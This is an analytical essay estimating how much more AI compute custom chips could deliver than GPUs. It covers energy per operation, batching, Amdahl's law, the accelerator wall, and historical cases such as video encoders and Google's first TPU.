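# Custom chips as a source of 10 to 100 times more AI compute, and how quickly they could supply it

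## What the claim says and what it is measured against

A custom AI chip is a processor designed for a narrow range of work, such as running language models. The usual alternative is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a programmable processor that does thousands of calculations at once and can run almost any AI model. GPUs sell to many buyers with different needs, so each buyer pays for some abilities it never uses. A chip without those abilities can do more of the work it was designed for with the same silicon and electricity. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is the best-known example.

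Some writers on AI progress claim that chips closely suited to AI work would yield 10 to 100 times more of it from the same budget, power supply or number of wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips). That would be a gain of one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in effective compute, which here means physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which hardware and software turn it into AI work. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* defines effective compute more narrowly, as compute times the quality of AI algorithms, so a better chip counts as more compute.

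The size of the gain matters to forecasters. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra counted hardware specialisation among the sources of cheaper computing, according to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats chip technology as one of three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress.

### What a chip designer fixes

A chip is an arrangement of transistors, tiny switches that designers group into arithmetic units and memory, connected by wiring. On most chips this arrangement is fixed at manufacture, but people can still change the program, the list of instructions that determines which numbers go to which arithmetic units and when. Specialising a chip means moving decisions from the program into the circuits.

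The program determines nearly everything that a central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in a laptop, does. Much of the chip's area is used to fetch instructions, predict which ones will come next and find some that can run at the same time. A GPU shares one stream of instructions among many arithmetic units. This suits neural networks, which repeat the same operation billions of times because their computation is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers.

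Designers of a custom accelerator go further and may lay out a grid of multipliers for exactly these products, fix how many digits each number carries, and plan the memory around how data moves through one family of models. Programmers can still load a different model if it uses the operations the designers planned for. The most specialized design is the hardwired-weight chip, which has a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, built into the silicon or its wiring. It runs only that model, so a developer who wants to run the next one needs another chip.

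The magazine article *FPGA Programming for the Masses* describes the same range, with general-purpose processors at one end and application-specific integrated circuits, or ASICs, at the other. The field-programmable gate array (FPGA) falls between them and is an exception to the rule about fixed arrangements, because its user can reconfigure the circuit after manufacture. In the article, an ASIC has a single fixed function, and changing that function requires new and very expensive circuits. People who argue about AI use the word more loosely, both for a TPU, which is programmable, and for a chip that can do only one thing, so a gain quoted for "an ASIC" could belong to either.

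A chip's design is fixed at tape-out, when the designers send it to the factory. If they later find an error, or if AI developers change the models, they need a new set of masks (the stencils the factory uses to print the circuit) and have to wait again.

### One question to a language model

AI developers use chips for training, which produces a model from data by repeatedly adjusting its weights, and for inference, which runs the finished model. A hardwired-weight chip can do only inference, because training has to change the weights and the chip's design fixes them. So even a hundredfold gain from such a chip would not change the cost of producing the next model.

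Inference has two phases, which place different demands on a chip. For example, suppose a model has 70 billion one-byte weights, and a user sends it 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gets 200 back. The chip is a hypothetical GPU whose memory delivers 3.5 trillion bytes a second and whose arithmetic units perform 1,000 trillion operations a second.

The chip first reads the question, a phase called prefill. All 1,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight once and use it 1,000 times. Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, which makes 140 trillion operations in all. These take 0.14 seconds, while fetching the weights takes only 0.02 seconds, so the arithmetic determines how long prefill takes.

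The model generates the answer in the decode phase, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch all the weights again, which still takes 0.02 seconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.00014 seconds. The user therefore gets 50 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Operators reduce this waste by serving many requests together, and the number of requests is called the batch size. At a batch size of 100, the chip fetches the weights once per step and uses them for 100 users, so it produces 5,000 tokens a second in total and each user still gets 50. In this simple model the benefit continues up to about 143 requests, where the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Real systems usually reach a limit earlier because each conversation also needs some memory of its own.

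The same GPU can produce 50 or 5,000 tokens a second, depending on how many users it serves at once. A seller who compares a custom chip with a GPU serving one user at a time can therefore report an enormous gain, most of which would disappear in a busy data centre. Operators can also specialise within inference by running its two phases, prefill and decode, on separate hardware, which is called disaggregated inference. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* mentions that Nvidia does this in its Rubin CPX platform.

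### Four meanings of "more compute"

"More compute" can mean more tokens per second from each chip, watt or dollar. It can also mean more tokens per second for a single user. The table compares the example GPU with a hypothetical custom chip that draws the same power and costs the same, but serves only four users at once, each very fast.

| | GPU | Custom chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users served together | 100 | 4 | |
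| Tokens per second for one user | 50 | 2,500 | 50 times |
| Tokens per second for the whole chip | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 times |
| Tokens per second per watt (both chips draw 1,000 watts) | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Tokens per second per $1,000 (both chips cost $30,000) | 167 | 333 | 2 times |

With the custom chip, a user would wait 40 seconds instead of 33 minutes for a 100,000-token chain of reasoning, which is very valuable for some purposes. But a company running a very large number of AI agents cares most about total output. If it has 100 megawatts for chips, it can run 100,000 of either kind, and the custom chips would produce 1 billion tokens a second, twice the 500 million it would get from GPUs.

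Measured gains in speed and energy efficiency can differ in the same way. By the mid-2000s, reconfigurable chips had run certain applications up to 500 times faster than a microprocessor, and the reported energy savings were 70 percent. A 70 percent saving means a little over three times as much work per unit of energy. The two figures may come from different applications, but the 500-fold speedup did not mean a 500-fold gain in energy efficiency.

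The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* aims to build intuition about very fast AI, and it considers the speed of a single request. It starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a task in about 1.5 seconds. It suggests that the time could fall to something like 10 milliseconds, a factor of 150. Only part of that would come from custom silicon, through further specialisation and hardwired weights. The essay also lists smaller models, a programming language that needs fewer tokens, and higher clock speeds with heavy cooling. Another suggestion, running ten copies in parallel and keeping the best answer, uses more compute to save time. The factor of 150 therefore should not be used as an estimate of how much more work a fixed fleet or power supply could do.

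### Where the range came from

People argued over the size of the gain mostly in comment threads and without much calculation. *Poll* (Kokotajlo and Nabeshima, January 2021) asked readers of LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk, which variables mattered most for how AI would turn out. The poll also ran on the related Alignment Forum, as *Which variables are most important for predicting and influencing how AI goes?*, where the researcher Steve Byrnes proposed the degree to which a future AI would depend on unusual hardware. He described a range from a custom chip that adds perhaps 10 percent to an algorithm that runs a trillion times faster on a quantum computer that only one company can build.

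Another participant thought the variable was too predictable to be very interesting. This person would have been surprised by a gain above 100 times and was willing to bet on less than 10, "compared to the hardware used by other major AI companies". They considered it obvious that the hardware would be 1,000 times faster than a consumer laptop's CPU. Byrnes was very unsure and had done very little thinking or research on the question, but replied that unusual hardware might plausibly change energy use by many orders of magnitude and would probably change other things by less. A hundredfold gain from replacing GPUs or TPUs with a custom ASIC seemed less surprising to Byrnes than a further hundredfold gain from something like optical computing.

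The figure of 10 to 1,000 times comes from a June 2021 LessWrong discussion of Google's use of machine learning to lay out parts of its next AI processor. One participant, who had worked with a Cornell team on hardware design tools but did not claim to be a hardware specialist, expected custom hardware to run novel tasks 10 to 1,000 times faster and existing workloads 2 to 50 times faster. The follow-up questions mentioned only the larger range, although the smaller one is the relevant range for a developer who already runs language models on GPUs.

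When asked for precedents, the same participant gave three multiples. Very good mathematical software was about 1.5 times faster than good software, GPUs had improved on CPUs by 5 to 10 times for deep learning, and TPUs had improved on Google's earlier combination of CPUs and GPUs by 15 to 30 times. Multiplied together, these give roughly the 100 to 400 times that the participant quoted. The calculation is shaky because some of the gain from CPU to GPU may be counted twice if the machines that Google replaced already included GPUs. It also starts from plain, unoptimised code on a CPU, which no serious AI developer was using by 2021.

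A critic in the thread disputed the extrapolation, arguing that each of those moves had raised the share of a chip's transistors that do useful arithmetic. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, and the critic said less than a factor of ten remained. The optimist mostly agreed, saying that TPUs were probably within about a factor of four of the practical best for what they do, that perhaps a factor of ten remained for hardware suited to a specific model, and that the figure of 1,000 had been a comparison with CPUs.

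The estimates nearly agree once the baseline is stated. If a perfect custom chip would be 1,000 times better than a CPU, and existing accelerators are already 100 to 400 times better than a CPU, then the custom chip would be 2.5 to 10 times better than existing accelerators. In January, the sceptic had offered to bet on an improvement of less than 10 times.

The optimist also argued that automated design might cut the time it takes to get from a new kind of model to a chip that suits it from years to days. That would be valuable even if the chip were no better at running that model than a TPU is at its own work. A chip engineer in the thread was less hopeful, because someone must still verify every design. Pressed for an estimate, the engineer guessed that in about three years specialised hardware would be twice as fast as the hardware available at the time, counting improvements of every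 kind.

People outside AI have given much larger numbers. In a separate discussion, a cryptography researcher offered a rule of thumb that moving highly parallel work to custom chips gives a 100,000-fold gain, citing the move from GPUs to dedicated Bitcoin-mining chips. The researcher acknowledged that neural networks were outside their field. The reply was that if commercial AI chips beat an ordinary GPU by anything like that much, nobody would be training models on GPUs. Custom chips usually gain by removing control circuitry, but that circuitry already accounts for little of the work when a GPU runs a neural network.

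Some of the disagreement would remain even if both sides used the same baseline. The optimist of June 2021 also thought that silicon with no programmability could be 100 times faster or more, but called it "terribly impractical" because of the cost and delay. The critic's ceiling does not rule out such a speedup, because it limits only how many transistors do useful work, and a chip with fixed weights might also save much of the energy used to move data.

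### What belongs in a baseline

To interpret a claimed gain, readers need to know more than which chip it was measured against. Kirchner (2022), in *Compute governance*, considered whether CPUs might make a comeback in machine learning and thought they probably would not. The evidence for a comeback was that in 2019 Chen and colleagues had trained a neural network 3.5 times faster on a 44-core CPU than on an Nvidia V100 GPU, and later work with Intel raised the figure to 7. Taken literally, these results would mean that specialisation had made training slower.

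But the comparison used a top-model CPU machine and a middling GPU machine. The CPU ran a new method that skipped most of the calculations, while the GPU did all of them. The task was also close to the worst case for a GPU, a kind of product recommendation in which nearly all the inputs are zero. One commenter pointed out that a fair test of the hardware would have run the new method on a chip designed with it in mind. The same commenter had said that a custom chip would run any algorithm "much better" than a general one, which turned out to mean up to 10 times better. Another had replied that the best custom chips gained only about 3 times on cryptocurrencies whose inventors had deliberately chosen calculations that suit such chips badly, compared with perhaps 10,000 times for moving video compression off a CPU.

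Identical chips can perform differently depending on their software and operating conditions. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* stresses the gap between a chip's theoretical performance and the work it does in practice, which depends on the compiler, the network between machines and how busy the operator keeps the hardware. Comparing peak figures ignores these factors, as does comparing a custom chip running carefully tuned software with a GPU running untuned software.

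The right baseline also depends on the question. A developer's possible lead over its competitors depends on how its chip compares with the ones they use, and some of them already have custom chips. If every large developer moved to chips that were five times better, none would gain on the others, but the world would get far more AI work from the same electricity. Measuring that increase in total AI work requires a comparison with the hardware that the same money or power would otherwise have bought.

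A chip's advantage also depends on when the comparison is made. Suppose a team designs a chip with ten times the performance per dollar of today's GPUs and needs three years to get it into service. If GPU performance per dollar doubles every two years, the chip's advantage over a new GPU will be about 3.5 times when it enters service.

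## Where a chip's energy goes and how much a custom design can save

Electricity limits how much computing a data centre can do, so reducing the energy used per operation could allow much more computing. The white paper *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2012) estimated that specialised hardware could be 100 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose unit, but said nobody knew how to achieve this at reasonable cost for broad classes of applications. The usual general-purpose processor in 2012 was a CPU. GPU designers have since achieved much of that gain, so a custom chip has less room to improve on a GPU.

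### The cost of one operation

Engineers measure this energy in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. A chip that uses one picojoule per operation can do a trillion operations a second for every watt. The classic figures come from Horowitz (2014), *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*. They apply to chips made with a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which was already old by then.

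| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit numbers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from memory outside the chip | 640 |

Fetching a number from outside the chip takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. A CPU also uses a lot of energy to handle each instruction, however simple the arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), put one instruction on a fairly modern CPU core at 250 picojoules, while a 16-bit addition takes 0.032, so nearly all the energy goes on handling the instruction.

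Better manufacturing has reduced the energy used for some of these steps more than others. According to a summary of Google's chip-design lessons published by the design-software company Cadence, the average operation took 2.6 times less energy at 7 nanometres than at 45, while reading on-chip memory took only 1.3 to 2.4 times less.

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives energy figures for Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre GPU, taken from published measurements. A 16-bit operation takes 0.70 picojoules in the A100's matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and 12.97 in its ordinary arithmetic units. Reading a byte takes 12.7 picojoules from the small memory beside each core, 37.7 from the cache that all cores share, and 104.9 from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory next to the chip. For the newer H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis,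 Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per matrix operation and 11.68 per bit read from HBM, or about 93 per byte. By these figures, the energy per matrix operation fell about 26 percent from the A100 to the H100, while the energy per byte read from HBM fell only 11 percent.

Much of the energy of a memory read is used on the GPU itself. In the A100 figures, the memory and its link use only 4.6 of the 13.1 picojoules per bit, and moving the bit around on the chip uses the other 8.5. A custom chip with the same memory would therefore cut the energy of a read by a factor of 2.8 at most, even if moving bits on the chip took no energy.

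### How GPUs removed most of the overhead

A designer can reduce overhead by making each instruction carry out more calculations. Google did this in its TPU with a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, called a systolic array, in which each multiplier passes numbers directly to its neighbours. Jouppi (2025) reports in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the array uses each number it fetches more than 100 times and cuts the overhead energy per calculation by more than a factor of ten.

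Nvidia added matrix instructions to its GPUs for the same reason. According to Dally, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs takes 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. The table combines that figure with Dally's energy figures for arithmetic, all for a 45-nanometre process, to show how much energy a designer could save by removing the overhead completely.

| GPU instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as share of total | Largest possible gain |
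|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 | 95% | 21 times |
| Four 16-bit multiply-and-adds | 6 | 83% | 6 times |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 21% | 1.27 times |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 | 16% | 1.19 times |

Dally gives the overhead as 2,000, 500, 22 and 16 percent. The fall looks even steeper in these figures because the first two are percentages of the arithmetic alone, while the last two are close to percentages of the total.

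Nvidia has an interest in showing that its GPUs waste little energy, but the A100 figures also suggest this. An operation in the A100's ordinary units uses about 18 times as much energy as one in its matrix units, close to the ratio of about 16 that Dally's numbers imply. Someone designing a chip only for matrix multiplication can therefore expect to save perhaps a fifth of this step's energy by removing instructions. The older hundredfold estimates assumed a baseline much closer to the first row of the table.

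### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Dally also explained how the peak speed of a single Nvidia GPU on inference rose about a thousandfold in ten years, from 4 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Shorter numbers contributed a factor of 16, complex instructions 12.5, better manufacturing 2.5, and sparsity 2. The sparsity gain comes from skipping half the multiplications when developers have set two of every four weights to zero.

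The factor of 16 comes from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. Multiplying two numbers by hand takes one small product for every pair of digits, so multiplying numbers a quarter as long takes about a sixteenth of the work. Horowitz's figures show about the same ratio, with 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one. But using shorter numbers reduces the energy for storing and moving them only by a factor of 4. The Next Platform's report on the talk attributed a factor of 4 to precision and 100 to architecture, so the split depends partly on how one counts the savings.

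By November 2024, the total gain in performance per chip had reached 5,000 times. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, now that Nvidia's B200 can work with 4-bit numbers, and a factor of 3 to manufacturing. Another factor of 2 comes from the B200 having twice as much silicon. Energy efficiency rose only 1,250 times, which implies that the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the oldest.

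These are peak rates, and they count an operation on 4-bit numbers as equal to one on 32-bit numbers, which is reasonable only if the model works about as well with the shorter numbers. Still, very little of the gain came from better transistors, and Nvidia achieved all of it on programmable chips. Because current GPUs already include these gains, a custom chip cannot gain the same factors over them again.

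### The gain as a product of factors

A custom chip's energy advantage over a GPU is roughly a product:

gain = (less overhead) × (smaller number formats) × (less data movement) × (higher utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's capacity that does useful work. The figures above give a rough size for each factor.

| Factor | Possible energy gain over a current GPU | Can GPUs adopt it? |
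|---|---|---|
| Less overhead | 1.2 to 1.3 times on matrix work | They already have most of it |
| Smaller number formats | For each halving, 2 times on data and up to about 4 on multiplication | Yes, in the next generation |
| Less data movement | Up to 2.8 times with the same HBM, about 8 if the data fit in small on-chip memories | Partly, through better memory and packaging |
| Higher utilisation | Up to about 1.3 times from avoiding wasted matrix work at small batches | Partly, through software and larger batches |

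The last row concerns padding, which arises because GPU matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), the H100's 16-bit matrix instruction always processes 64 rows, so a chip that serves one user fills one row and pads the other 63 with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found the same problem on the A100, where small batches led to as many as 64 operations for each useful one. Multiplying by zero takes little energy, however, and most of the energy goes elsewhere. The padding took at most 20.5 percent of the energy that varies with the work, so a custom chip that avoided it would gain at most a factor of 1.26.

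Number formats are the easiest factor for a GPU maker to copy. Nvidia treats experimental accelerators as test beds for future GPU cores, and its best-known test chip performs 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, against 9 trillion for the H100, according to Dally. This tenfold gain is weaker support for the larger claims about custom hardware than it appears, because the test chip used 4-bit numbers while the H100 figure is for 8-bit ones, and half of the test inputs were zero. The chip also ran at its lowest voltage, 0.46 volts. Its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, and low voltages go with low speeds, so matching its top-speed output at this efficiency probably takes about 12 times as much silicon. A developer short of electricity might accept that, but one short of wafers would not. The chip measures only 0.153 square millimetres and can hold only a tiny part of a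 language model, so the result is little guide to the energy needed to move weights.

Dally expects another factor of 10 from sparsity, number formats and data movement together. His forecast covers hardware in general, including Nvidia's own GPUs. A custom chip that reached it first would have a temporary lead, which would shrink as GPUs adopted the same techniques.

Multiplying the largest number in each row would overstate the gain. Cutting overhead and padding saves energy on arithmetic, but better memory doesn't, and few workloads spend a large share of their energy on both arithmetic and memory.

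### Amdahl's law

The standard way to handle this is Amdahl's law. If a designer makes a share f of the energy or time G times cheaper and leaves the rest alone, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/G)

Suppose arithmetic uses half of a chip's energy and a new design cuts that half by a factor of 100. The chip then uses 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the original energy, so it is 1.98 times as efficient. If arithmetic used no energy at all, the chip would be only twice as efficient. In general, if a design improves only the operations that use a fraction f of the energy, the efficiency gain can't exceed 1/(1 − f). A tenfold gain therefore requires improving operations that use at least 90 percent of the energy, and a hundredfold gain requires improving those that use at least 99 percent.

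The limit also applies outside the chip. An Nvidia server with eight H100s has a rated power of 11.3 kilowatts, of which the GPUs account for 5.6. If custom chips did the same work as the GPUs using no electricity, and the rest of the server stayed the same, the server would do only about twice as much work per watt. Efficiency can rise further if the custom chips draw as much power as the GPUs but do ten times the work, because the other 5.7 kilowatts are then spread over ten times the output. The processors, network and cooling around the chips would have to keep up, though.

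*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) pointed out, before large language models existed, that most CPU applications use more energy in the memory system than in the processor. More efficient arithmetic doesn't reduce the energy used by memory accesses, so specialised circuits could give very large savings only where the memory sat mostly idle, which happens when a program reuses the same small set of data many times.

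*Defying Moore*, an article on specialised chips, applies the same law to speed, with a separate factor for each kind of work:

speedup = 1 / (r_b/s_b + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Here r is the share of running time that depends on memory bandwidth (b), computing power (c) or delays (l), and s is the speedup of that share. By the article's estimate, moving a design from 12 to 3 nanometres makes computing 14.5 times faster but doesn't increase memory bandwidth. A typical language model spends 64 percent of its running time on computing, so the whole workload runs 2.5 to 2.9 times faster. Memory would also limit the speedup from a custom design with much faster arithmetic but ordinary memory.

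### When removing weight reads helps

Reading weights from memory is the biggest target for a custom chip. A model with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. Reading all the weights for each token takes 1.19 milliseconds at a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, so a chip serving one user cannot exceed about 840 tokens a second.

Larger batches share each read of the weights among more users, until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The H100 version in *Dissecting GPU Utilization* can do about 214 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight needs two operations per user, so the two times are equal at about 54 users. With 16-bit weights, they would be equal at about 214 users.

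In practice, users' conversations often become the limit first. The model stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache, which it has to read again for each new token. Patel and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that this part of the work depends on memory bandwidth at any batch size, because every user has a separate cache. For Llama 3 8B, a model of the size in the example, they put the cache at 537 megabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes for one of 128,000. At the shorter length, eight users' caches together are larger than the weights. At the longer length, a single user's cache is more than four times the size of the weights, so a chip that never had to read the weights would be only 1.23 times faster.

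The energy gain from removing weight reads follows a simple formula. Let W be the energy needed to read the weights once, k the energy of the work that each user needs separately for one token, and b the number of users in the batch. The gain is

1 + W / (b × k)

The H100 figures from Vartziotis and colleagues give a W of 0.37 joules. For one token, the arithmetic takes 0.008 joules, and reading the cache takes 0.006 joules in a 512-token conversation and 0.05 joules in a 4,096-token one.

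| Users served together | Gain with 512-token conversations | Gain with 4,096-token conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 times | 7.4 times |
| 10 | 3.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 1.3 times | 1.06 times |

The calculation leaves out idle power and some of the traffic on the chip, so the exact numbers matter less than how quickly the gain falls. It is more than 10 times for one user, or a few, with short conversations, but almost nothing in a busy data centre with long conversations.

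The table also assumes that the weights take no energy to read once they are no longer in HBM, which would be nearly true if designers built them into the circuits. If the chip instead reads them from small on-chip memories, which takes about an eighth of the energy of reading from HBM, the top figure drops from 27 to about 6. Those memories also take up a lot of space. The A100's shared cache holds 40 megabytes, so 4 gigabytes of weights would fill the caches of 100 such chips.

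Batching is less effective in mixture-of-experts models, where each token uses only some of the weights and different users' tokens need different ones. Mixtral has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for each token. A large batch may need nearly all of them, so it takes about 3.6 times as many users for each weight read to serve as many tokens as in a model that uses every weight for every token. Removing weight reads therefore stays worthwhile at larger batch sizes.

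The gain is small for prefill and training, which use each weight for many tokens at a time. Karfakis and colleagues simulated chips that kept the A100's arithmetic circuits but had memory stacked directly on top of the processor, where reading it takes less energy. At a limit of 250 watts, the best designs were 1.85 times as fast as a 400-watt A100 on decode, but only 1.17 times as fast on training. With a more advanced manufacturing process for the arithmetic circuits as well, they were 2.06 and 1.47 times as fast. The best chip for decode had no shared cache, while the best one for training kept a quarter of the A100's. But a compromise design came within 5 percent of both, so most of the gain came from the new memory, which GPU makers could also use, and very little from specializing in one kind of work.

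Memory that uses more energy per bit can still produce more tokens per joule. In another simulation, the same researchers compared HBM with larger memories that use more energy per bit. HBM was the most efficient when each user received more than 20 tokens a second. At lower speeds, the larger memories could hold more conversations at once, and one of them produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM, although reading each bit took 1.4 times as much energy. A custom chip with very fast but small memory may therefore be efficient only for users who need fast responses.

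### The accelerator wall

The estimates so far describe the gain available from one redesign. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that designers cannot keep finding such gains, because there are only so many ways to turn a fixed calculation into circuits. Once designers have found the good ones, specialised chips will improve only as long as transistors do.

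To test this, they used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much chips should gain from manufacturing alone. They then divided the actual improvement of various specialised chips by the improvement the model predicted. The result, which they called the chip specialisation return, measures how much better designers became at using the transistors they had.

For dedicated Bitcoin-mining chips, performance per square millimetre rose 510 times in under four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for a factor of only 1.7. Video decoders became up to 64 times faster, but the best ones used their transistors no more effectively than the oldest one did. In GPU graphics, speed rose 13 to 16 times over several generations, while the gain from better design stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 times. The exception was the first move to a new kind of chip,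 such as from a CPU to a dedicated Bitcoin miner, which brought a very large one-time gain.

For neural networks, by contrast, the return on reconfigurable chips had improved by up to six times in a few years, because researchers were still finding better algorithms. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this improvement to level off as the field matured. For 5-nanometre chips, which they took to be the last generation, they projected a further gain of 2.1 to 3.4 times in speed and 2.7 to 3.5 times in energy efficiency. They warned that neural networks, with only four years of data, were harder to predict than older applications.

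AI chips have since improved much more than that. In Dally's 2024 figures, peak inference speed rose from 125 trillion operations a second on Nvidia's V100 of 2017 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, a factor of 160. The projection was for reconfigurable chips running real networks, so comparing it with these peak speeds is only an indirect test. A factor of about 16 also came from using numbers a quarter as long, sparsity and twice as much silicon. But shorter numbers and sparsity are forms of specialisation, and the projection allowed for little gain from them.

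Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports much slower growth. The energy efficiency of GPUs for machine learning doubled every 3.0 years, which would give a factor of 16 in 12 years, compared with Dally's 1,250. Most of the difference is probably because Dally's figure includes the benefit of switching to shorter numbers and matrix instructions. Without such changes, progress looks much closer to what Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected.

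Their projection for neural networks was therefore probably too low, but their explanation holds up fairly well. The largest gains since 2012 came from changes that designers can make only once or a few times. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and only two more are possible, which would leave a single bit. Matrix instructions have already reduced overhead to about a fifth of the energy or less. The blog Computer Architecture Today makes a similar point about parallelism, which helps only while manufacturers can supply more transistors and the chip has enough power to run them.

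There is still some room for better design. In simulations, *Defying Moore* found that a specialised but programmable 12-nanometre chip could outperform the H100, which is made on a 5-nanometre process. The paper estimates that the finer process is worth up to 2.6 times on language models. If both results are right, the same design at 5 nanometres should beat the H100 by a similar factor, which would be valuable but well short of ten times.

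A slowdown would also affect GPUs, which would help anyone developing a custom chip. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, a custom chip's advantage over GPUs shrinks by a factor of 2.7 during a three-year project. With a doubling time of four years, it would shrink by a factor of only 1.7.

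## What earlier moves from general to special hardware gained

Chip designers have often moved work from general-purpose to specialised hardware, with gains of roughly 10 to 1,000 times in the best-documented cases. Most of the gain from better design came in one jump, when designers moved the work off a CPU or an early GPU that was badly suited to it. These cases are therefore better evidence of the gain from moving work off a CPU than of the gain from replacing a current AI chip.

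### A processor turned into a video encoder

The most controlled evidence comes from *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011). The researchers started with four small general-purpose processors running H.264, a video compression standard, and changed the hardware step by step until it came close to a chip designed only for H.264. Before the changes, the processors used 500 times as much energy per frame as the dedicated chip. Better manufacturing does not explain the gap, because the researchers had adjusted the dedicated chip's figures to a 90-nanometre process.

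| Hardware | Energy relative to the dedicated chip | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processors | 500 times | |
| With wider, GPU-style instructions | 50 times | 10 times |
| With units built for each part of the algorithm | about 3 times | 16 times |
| Dedicated chip | 1 | about 3 times |

The wider instructions worked on up to 18 numbers at once. Any program with many similar calculations could use such hardware, but it recovered only a factor of 10. Video compression mostly uses simple arithmetic on 8-bit to 16-bit numbers. Each operation takes a fraction of a picojoule, while each instruction on the original processors took about 140 picojoules. Even with more than ten operations per cycle, about 90 percent of the energy still went to overhead.

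The next factor of 16 required hardware specific to the algorithm. More than half of the original energy was spent searching the previous frame for a matching block of pixels. For this search, the researchers built a grid that compared 256 pairs of pixels in one cycle. They also built storage that could shift a whole image block sideways or up and down, so the grid could reuse pixels already beside it. This part of the encoder became 200 to 300 times as efficient as on the original processors. Each part of the algorithm needed two or three special units, and designing them took a thorough understanding of both the algorithm and the hardware.

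The last stage of compression gained almost nothing from the wider instructions because it works through its data in sequence. It had used only 1.7 percent of the energy at first, but by Amdahl's law, leaving it unchanged would have limited the whole encoder to a 59-fold gain in efficiency. The researchers had to change the algorithm itself to make this stage 8 times as efficient.

The pixel grid works much like the matrix units in TPUs and current GPUs, where one instruction starts hundreds of operations and the data stay close to the arithmetic units. For matrix multiplication, GPU designers have already achieved the equivalent of the factors of 10 and 16. The remaining gain on arithmetic should be closer to the last factor of 3, and Dally's figures for instruction overhead suggest it is even smaller.

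Hameed and colleagues also expected a dedicated chip to have little advantage over a processor on work that spends most of its energy on memory. They thought programmers could get around this by switching to simpler arithmetic and fetching less data. AI developers have since done both, by using numbers with fewer bits and larger batches, but those changes help GPUs too.

### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its speech-recognition networks would double the computing its data centres had to do. It set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and had the chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in service by 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) compares the TPU with the Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was using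 at the time, on six neural networks representing 95 percent of its inference work.

The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, weighted by how much Google used each network. These figures compare single chips, and a K80 GPU card contains two. In performance per watt, servers with TPUs were 17 to 34 times better than CPU servers and 14 to 16 times better than GPU servers. The better-known figures, 41 to 83 times for the CPU and 25 to 29 times for the GPU, leave out the power used by the host server, which a TPU needs to work.

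The gain also depended heavily on the network.

| Type of network (two of each) | Share of TPU use, July 2016 | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind | 61% | 41 and 18.5 times | 16.7 and 60 times |
| LSTMs, which process sequences such as text | 29% | 3.5 and 1.2 times | 8 and 1 times |
| Convolutional networks, mostly for images | 5% | 40 and 71 times | 25 and 26 times |

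The LSTMs are the closest in purpose to today's language models, and one of them came from Google's translation system. On the other LSTM, the TPU was no faster than the GPU. Both LSTMs needed many weights for each calculation, and the TPU's memory delivered only 34 gigabytes a second, against the K80's 160. The TPU's multipliers were active in only about a tenth of the cycles.

Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's type of memory would have made the first TPU two to three times as fast on average, for about 10 watts more. A better custom chip was therefore possible in 2015, but the largest improvement the TPU lacked was a type of memory that GPUs already used.

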